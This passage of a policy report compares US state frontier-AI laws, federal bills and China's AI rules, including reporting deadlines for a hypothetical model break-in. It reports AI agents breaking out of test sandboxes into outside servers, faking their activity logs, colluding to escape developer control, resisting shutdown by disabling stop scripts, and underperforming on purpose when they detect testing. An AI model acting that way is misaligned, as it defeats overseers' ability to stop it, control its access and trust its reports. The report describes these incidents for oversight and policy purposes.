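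The report can be brief, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. State leaders will receive anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Large developers must also send each state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

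### An example: a model breaks out during a test

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that one of its models broke into another company's servers during a hacking test. The model operates partly in New York. The break-in injured nobody and caused little damage.

The deadlines apply only if the event meets the definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured no one, so it cannot count as theft of model weights or loss of control, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the break-in under that category and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every means available to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test measured hacking skill, not deception. The hardest condition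 to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in caused no injury and limited financial damage.

California officials also concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July. A regulator could also argue that agents that work together to escape their developer's control show the kind of danger the law describes, but the developer would have to accept that argument before it filed a report.

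In the January example, the developer would therefore probably not have to file an incident report in either state. The table shows how different facts would change this answer, assuming the developer learns all of them on that Monday morning.

| What the developer finds | California | New York | Federal AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in with no injury, little damage and no deception | No incident report | No incident report | No report |
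| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report to Cal OES by 26 January | Report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on 14 January | No report |
| Loss of control that injured someone | Report to Cal OES by 26 January | Report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on 14 January | No report |
| A critical safety incident that puts life in imminent danger | Alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 12 January | Alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 12 January | No report |

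The federal answer never changes, because no AI statute requires a report and the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

If the developer assesses what the break-in implies about catastrophic risk from internal use, it must summarize that assessment in its next regular filing to both states. Neither act sets a minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a gap gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

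### Closing the reporting gap

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Newsom's office says the law is designed to allow updates as threats change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to take up the definition of a reportable incident separately.

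New York has more flexibility because DIGIT can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. DIGIT could probably ask for more information about break-ins without a new statute.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, even if no one is harmed. These would include unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures. Less urgent reports would have later deadlines so that staff could deal with the incident first. This proposal would fit the 2026 break-ins much better than the current definition. Requiring reports only after mass injury provides little early warning.

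The states also differ in what information they can share. SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the federal government, but its sharing provision does not cover summaries of internal-use assessments. DIGIT can share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

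### New York's registry and the penalties

New York requires large frontier developers to register, which California does not. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Those that do not register may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

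To register, a company files a statement listing its offices, contacts and main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5%, while a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least half. The company does not have to pass any test, so registration is not a safety licence. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information or the model's ownership changes, and pay a share of the cost of oversight. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

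Other violations carry much larger fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each one, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers far less. The original RAISE Act would have allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

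Enforcement is only beginning. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws and was still hiring for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

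### The federal effort to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Alston & Bird says it challenges state laws that the administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, which is called pre-emption, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore puts pressure on states, mainly through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to their federal broadband funding, according to IAPP.

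Despite this pressure, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law but keeps the shorter reporting deadline, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registry a week after the November midterms.

The Democrats' victory in both chambers makes it harder for the administration to override state laws without a federal replacement, because from January any bill to do so would need Democratic votes. Trump could still veto a federal law he thought too strict, and the Justice Department can sue states without Congress's approval. State laws will most likely stay in force unless a court blocks them or the two parties agree on a replacement.

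### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, House members introduced two bipartisan bills that would give the federal government direct power over dangerous models.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would impose duties on developers according to their size, including risk-management frameworks and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would also provide for audits and licensed independent verifiers, which SB 53 lacks.

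The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the same thresholds for that risk as the state laws: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. This would give the Commerce Department clearer authority than the export law it used against Fable 5, but the threshold for using it would be much higher. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, the government would have had trouble meeting that threshold.

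Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report reposted by Lieu's office.

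Accounts differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware describes a power over deployed models that cause catastrophic harm, while the report on Lieu's site refers to systems that could cause it. If the department had to wait for harm to occur, it could only limit that harm.

The main problem at OpenAI was that staff were slow to notice what the agents were doing. Staff could already stop the agents, so a kill switch requirement would not have solved this problem. The requirement would be more useful if developers also had to monitor their internal tests and report what they found.

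The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts. Besides disclosure and court review, it suggests letting Congress reverse a decision to restrict a model. The conditions for emergency action and the duty to consult other officials would limit these powers, but consultation within one administration does little to prevent political favouritism.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lieu said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

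### One national rule or separate state laws

Supporters of a national rule argue that frontier AI is a national security matter and that states lack the expertise and authority to handle it. Arnold and Llerena largely agree, although they also want stronger state reporting. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House who opposed SB 1047, prefers federal regulation and has called for a national AI safety institute. A single law would also spare companies from reporting the same incident to several states on different deadlines.

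That burden is fairly small for now because California and New York share their main definitions and require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects. A large developer can write one framework for both states and meet the shorter of their deadlines. The burden would grow if more states wrote their own definitions or if New York added many new reporting rules.

Those who want to keep state laws point out that Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing one, developers would have no binding duty to publish a safety framework or report a critical incident. Congress can also learn from state laws what works. The 2026 break-ins showed that the states' shared definition of an incident is too narrow, and a national law that copied it would have the same flaw.

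The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have already moved towards the states' position. Nat Purser, a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, had concerns about an earlier draft but welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" and auditing provisions.

Both state laws also let their regulators accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then follow one national procedure, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Congress could extend this workable compromise to the laws' other duties, overriding them only where it replaces them with equally strict federal ones.

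## What Chinese law already requires of AI developers

Unlike the American state laws, China's rules usually require a company to satisfy the CAC, the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the public. The CAC's review mainly tests whether the chatbot's answers contain illegal or politically unacceptable content. It does not test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

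The main rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies the duty to assess and file to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but a general chatbot that anyone can ask about the news would easily fit.

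### From the first filing to launch

A start-up in Shanghai that has trained its own language model and wants to launch a chatbot must file its algorithm, test the model, and file the chatbot as a service.

The duty to file algorithms is older than the chatbot rules. It comes from regulations that took effect in March 2022 and cover programs that recommend, rank, search for or generate online content, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must describe the algorithm to the CAC and submit its own assessment of it. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended this duty to companies that supply the technology behind another firm's service.

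The 2023 measures add a security assessment, and the CAC now keeps a separate register of generative AI services. The start-up applies through its local internet office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that registration began as a light requirement that companies could meet after launch. Regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". The measures set no deadline for the regulators' decision.

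If a company builds its chatbot by simply connecting to another firm's model, and that model already has a filing, the company only has to register with the local internet office instead of making its own filing. Either way, the product must show users the model's name and official number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Both registers grew more in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Foreign companies can also complete the national filing. In November, Apple's filing for Apple Intelligence expanded to cover tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with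 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### The security tests and their pass marks

The start-up can find the tests in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

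The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the company samples the source for "illegal and unhealthy" information. If such material makes up more than 5% of the sample, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, the company samples the data again, applies the same limit, and then filters everything that remains.

To test the model, the company must build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. The first has at least 2,000 questions and tests whether the model's answers are acceptable. The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it must answer. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords and update it every week.

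| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
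| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before the service's filters remove anything. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

The standard also has no separate pass mark for each risk. If one risk accounted for 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 could still score 97.5%. This may be tolerable when the risk is an occasional rude answer, but it would be a poor way to test for a rare but catastrophic danger, where giving one accurate answer to someone who intends harm could be enough to cause a disaster.

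### Political content comes first

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also include separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine more concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or region. The rest cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services (such as medical information).

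The 17 risks in the two groups on core values and discrimination must be tested most heavily. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of them and at least 20 on each of the other risks. The bank of questions that the model must refuse needs to cover only the 17.

A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the model must answer a bank of questions on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. It has to discuss these subjects within the state's limits, which is technically harder than blocking a list of words and gives developers a reason to train those limits into the model.

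None of the 31 risks concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Broader headings would still cover some dangerous answers. Instructions for poisoning someone could count as endangering another person's health, and instructions for a bomb as promoting terrorism or violence. But the tests assess the content of answers to a set of questions, not how much the model could help a skilled attacker, so a model that matched Mythos Preview at hacking would not fail because of that skill.

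The standard does include some ordinary computer security requirements. Developers must audit their code for flaws, check the model for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, and keep the systems that train the model separate from those that run it. These duties are useful, mostly for protecting the model and its users from attackers, but meeting them doesn't show whether the model itself could carry out an attack.

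### Labels and supervision after launch

Chinese rules have required two kinds of label on AI-made content since 1 September 2025. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The other is hidden in the metadata stored with the file and identifies the service that made the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files and warn other users if they find one. The start-up would have to build labelling into its chatbot, and a video platform would have to check what the chatbot's users later post.

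The start-up's other duties continue for as long as the service runs. Under the standard, it must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service, screen what users type, and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. It must also have a system for repeating the safety assessment after important model updates.

The 2023 measures also make the provider responsible for what its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must act against them, keep records and report the violation. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. American officials have no general power of this kind over frontier developers.

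The measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it in China.

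### Internal use, research, exports and open weights

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such services. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and have its own engineers use it for months without filing anything under these measures. California, by contrast, asks large developers for summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

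A model that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad also falls outside the measures. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions likewise excluded both in-house use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

How the measures apply to open-weight models is less clear, because they do not mention them. The measures regulate whoever provides a service to the public, including through a programming interface, so a developer that only posts weights online can reasonably argue that it does not have to file. A company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China must file or register. DeepSeek and other developers that publish weights also run chatbots in China, so the tests indirectly cover many open-weight models. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model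 to drop its refusals, and the filing rules provide no way to correct that copy.

Newer ethics rules may cover some of this gap. On 20 March 2026, several Chinese regulators issued measures on the ethical review of AI. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, even if they do not plan a public launch. Some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. The measures cover more research than the chatbot rules do, although organisations review most projects themselves.

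### The 2026 rules on agents

A standard for judging chatbot answers is poorly suited to agents, which can cause harm through their actions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had treated agents as a separate subject for regulation.

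China's guidelines on AI agents both promote and restrict them. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. Agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves. Users must be able to see what an agent does and make the final decision.

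Regulators are issuing more detailed rules one product at a time. On 6 November the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. Xinhua reports that it calls for risk assessments and better testing before such devices can connect to China's telecoms networks. A manufacturer adding or upgrading an agent through a software update must first draw up a plan, have experts assess it and consult others. The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, which matters because an agent on a phone may be able to open a banking app or send messages.

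The general procedure for agents still looks unfinished. Zhao Jingwu, in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a December article in Legal Daily, describes a new five-year plan for digital development. The plan includes commitments to refine the filing of generative AI and to improve assessment and filing for agents, human-like companions and models that run on a user's own device. Zhao is especially concerned about agents that get out of control and attack networks. They can scan for flaws, guess passwords and write phishing emails nonstop, while defenders still depend on people. That danger is much closer to the 2026 break-ins than any of the 31 risks on the standard's list.

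### AI companions

Five government bodies published rules on AI companions on 10 April, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants, and study and research tools are exempt if they do not offer such interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

Providers of humanlike AI services may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). They also may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate people into bad decisions. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a security assessment to the provincial internet office. The ban on political content also applies to these services, and Xinhua lists it first in its summary of prohibited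 conduct.

All providers must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them, for instance with a pop-up message.

Companies changed their products before anyone had published a penalty under the rules. Tencent's Yuanbao removed a feature for building personal agents on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. In 宋 and 温 (2026), *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, the Peking University law professor Xue Jun attributes these closures to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the rules. Companies could not tell how emotional a conversation had to be to count as emotional interaction, so they withdrew the whole feature.

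Xue expects little effect on agents that help people work. He says China writes a separate rule for each use of AI that causes a recognised social problem. This approach can produce specific rules quickly, as it did for AI companions. It works less well for a general ability such as hacking, which is not tied to any one product and may exist before the developer has a product.

### Enforcement in 2026

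The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns, in which regulators search many services for the same kind of violation. In February 2026 it acted against accounts and platforms spreading unlabeled AI-generated falsehoods, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The sanctions against ByteDance's apps Jianying and Jimeng AI also concerned labels.

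Regulators also ran a broader campaign against the misuse of AI applications. By July, they had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information in its first phase, according to Merits & Tree's July issue. The product count is over six times the number of services and applications on the two registers at the end of October. It may include small tools and repeat versions, but it suggests that many products reach the Chinese public without going through the filing system or break the rules after filing.

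These totals come from the regulator and combine minor cases with serious ones. They show that the CAC can act on a large scale against content and missing labels. None of the actions described here concerned a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or evade control.

### Whether the system makes frontier models safer

One argument for the Chinese system is that its regulator already has legal powers and experience. The CAC has a legal procedure for reviewing public services and the power to suspend them and demand technical explanations, whereas the US Commerce Department had to rely on a disputed reading of export law to stop access to Fable 5. CAC staff have processed more than 1,200 filings, and the system now covers phone-based models and AI companions as well as ordinary chatbots. If Beijing wanted to test whether models help with pathogens or cyberattacks, it could add those tests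 to a process that companies already know.

Some current requirements would also help with more serious dangers. Companies have to train refusals into their models, watch for attempts to bypass them and retest after updates, which makes them better prepared to stop misuse.

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees the same powers as a warning. He argues that a light registration duty became a licence, giving the government a veto over which AI products people can use and what they may say. He writes that a safety condition in the United States could become a licence in the same way if a later administration objected to a model's opinions. He names no model that Chinese regulators refused, and the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how often it uses this veto. Still, the standard's list of risks strongly supports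 the charge of censorship.

The regulator's tests cover mostly political content, though it could test for dangerous abilities as well. Whether a developer must file depends on the service's influence over public opinion, not on its model's capabilities, so a frontier model and a much weaker chatbot face the same pass marks. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

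China's planned AI law and its emerging standards on loss of control could introduce more relevant tests. Testers would need different skills from those used to mark 1,000 answers. To measure hacking ability, they have to let an agent work for hours in a sandbox and then understand what it did. The review would also have to cover models that companies keep internal, like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

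## China's planned AI law and its standards against loss of control

China's government has promised a general AI law and safety standards that cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Both could address dangers that the chatbot tests miss, but neither has an official date. Since 2024, a Chinese standards committee has published guidance that describes loss of control in increasingly concrete terms, but developers have no legal duty to follow it.

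### What the government has promised

China's state planning agency, the NDRC, will speed up work on the AI law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a 31 July report by the technology site IT之家. The agency's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that day that China needed a system to monitor AI risks, issue warnings and respond to emergencies. Jiang also promised action on AI's effects on the economy, jobs and income distribution.

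On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government plans a basic, comprehensive law to unify the legal system for AI, according to Caixin. Separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

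Those standards could cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 chatbot rules leave out. What they would require at those stages is still unknown.

The plans for workers are just as general. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, says the government will monitor job losses, protect displaced workers and update outdated rules. The summary gives no estimate of the jobs at risk and describes no support programme.

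Wang gave no date for a draft law, its submission to the legislature or the standards. In March the justice minister had promised faster research into an AI law. At a UN meeting in August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, was still speaking of research, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The NDRC went a little further by promising to speed up the law itself, but only the legislature can pass it. Its Standing Committee normally discusses a bill at three sessions before voting. Neither IT之家 nor Caixin mentions a bill before the committee.

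Scholars have written drafts of their own. A team at Zhejiang University published a proposed text in October, but it has no official standing.

Two other legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, described the likely order of events in July, in an interview that appears in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). China writes rules for particular sectors first, they said, and will pass a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place". They set out four priorities for the next three to five years:

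- helping data, algorithms and computing power circulate
- strengthening algorithm registration and security assessments, and moving them from regulations into higher-level law
- dividing legal responsibility between developers, providers and users
- linking Chinese law to global rules.

Moving the existing filing duties into a statute would give regulators firmer authority. But loss of control is not among the four priorities, and the scholars would begin by removing barriers to AI development. China could therefore pass a general law that does little about the most dangerous models.

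### How the standards came to cover loss of control

China's most detailed official text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the CAC. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024.

In the first version, TC260 described loss of control as a distant possibility in which a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, Framework 2.0, it added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival.

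In Framework 2.0, TC260 also warned that terrorists could use AI to retrieve information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the document perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models knowledge with military uses. Their paper, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, adds that the framework covers nearly 30 risks without making clear which ones the Party prioritizes.

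TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It no longer treats loss of control as only a scenario, and cites industry reports of incidents that have already happened. In these reports, some models refused to shut down and changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid their actions. Models also broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last description fits the Hugging Face break-in, although the passage names no company.

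TC260 concludes from these cases that people may be unable to interrupt a model or trust the results of its safety tests. It adds in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that this may happen faster than people can foresee or control.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes the new emphasis to AI agents. He said in China Central Television's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what they do online can now affect the physical world.

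### Recommended safeguards and their legal force

Framework 2.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data, and that people make the final decisions at critical stages of a system's operation. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator halt the system at once.

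The advice on open-weight models is much weaker. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but the only countermeasure it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Framework 3.0 at least acknowledges that a developer cannot repair every copy of an open model.

Framework 3.0 keeps a grading system that TC260 introduced in 2025. The system rates AI by how capable it is, what it does and how widely people use it, and the safeguards should match the grade. An agent that helps run a power grid would need much stricter controls than a shop's chatbot. The new version also has an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents.

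Companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

None of this is mandatory. But Wen notes that regulators can use the framework to assess the companies they supervise, so a developer that ignores it takes some risk. Similar guidelines on agents, from May 2026, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

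The framework can also lead to binding rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labels for AI-made content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

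Labels are a favourable example, though, because they help control online content, which was already the CAC's priority, and an inspector can easily check whether a video has one. A rule on loss of control would need reliable tests for deception and sandbox escape, which experts in every country are still working out how to run.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website published the first part of the essay, including this warning, under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

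According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI rapidly improving itself.

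The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere the essay blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for clubs that shut out developing countries. It proposes that governments start with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It does not propose slowing AI development or limiting what models can do.

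Even so, the essay calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in almost the same words that Jiang used in July and TC260 in September. Framework 3.0 also mentions risks to human survival, alongside risks to national security and the public interest. The repeated wording suggests an agreed official line on preparing for emergencies. The essay's claim that models are already evading their constraints is bolder, but it closely matches the incidents that TC260 had listed two months earlier.

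### Tests by Chinese laboratories and state institutes

There is some evidence that Chinese institutions are acting on these warnings by testing models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. None crossed its "red lines", the thresholds beyond which it considered the risk intolerable. Those first results are now dated, because they came a year before Kimi K3 and the break-ins of 2026.

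EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Two months of data are weak evidence of a trend. Universities host most of the research groups, so the count mostly doesn't reflect what companies do before they release a model.

Government testing has prioritized risks other than loss of control. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models by July. It covers problems including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model could do well on tests for these problems and still be able to break out of a sandbox.

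An official has admitted that more basic testing is missing too. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media in September that China urgently needed experts to test regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how strong models' safeguards are. Li's three layers of checking may be well designed, but CNR does not report any results, the number of models tested or the name of any outside auditor.

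In August, in one of the clearest tests of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese models can therefore evade controls much as American ones did. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and envisage independent researchers auditing open models. But China has not proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic has advocated.

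In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Progress since then probably hasn't closed the gap, given what Wang Zhiwei said eleven months later.

Some Chinese developers are working towards the self-improvement that TC260 warns about. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond human ability. If so, they may see less need to prepare for a system that outwits the people supervising it.

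### Whether Beijing fears the technology itself

Some observers think Chinese leaders have come to fear AI itself. Others think they talk about safety to win influence abroad and strengthen the Party's control at home.

| Evidence | If Beijing fears the technology | If safety language serves diplomacy and Party control | Observed by early December 2026 |
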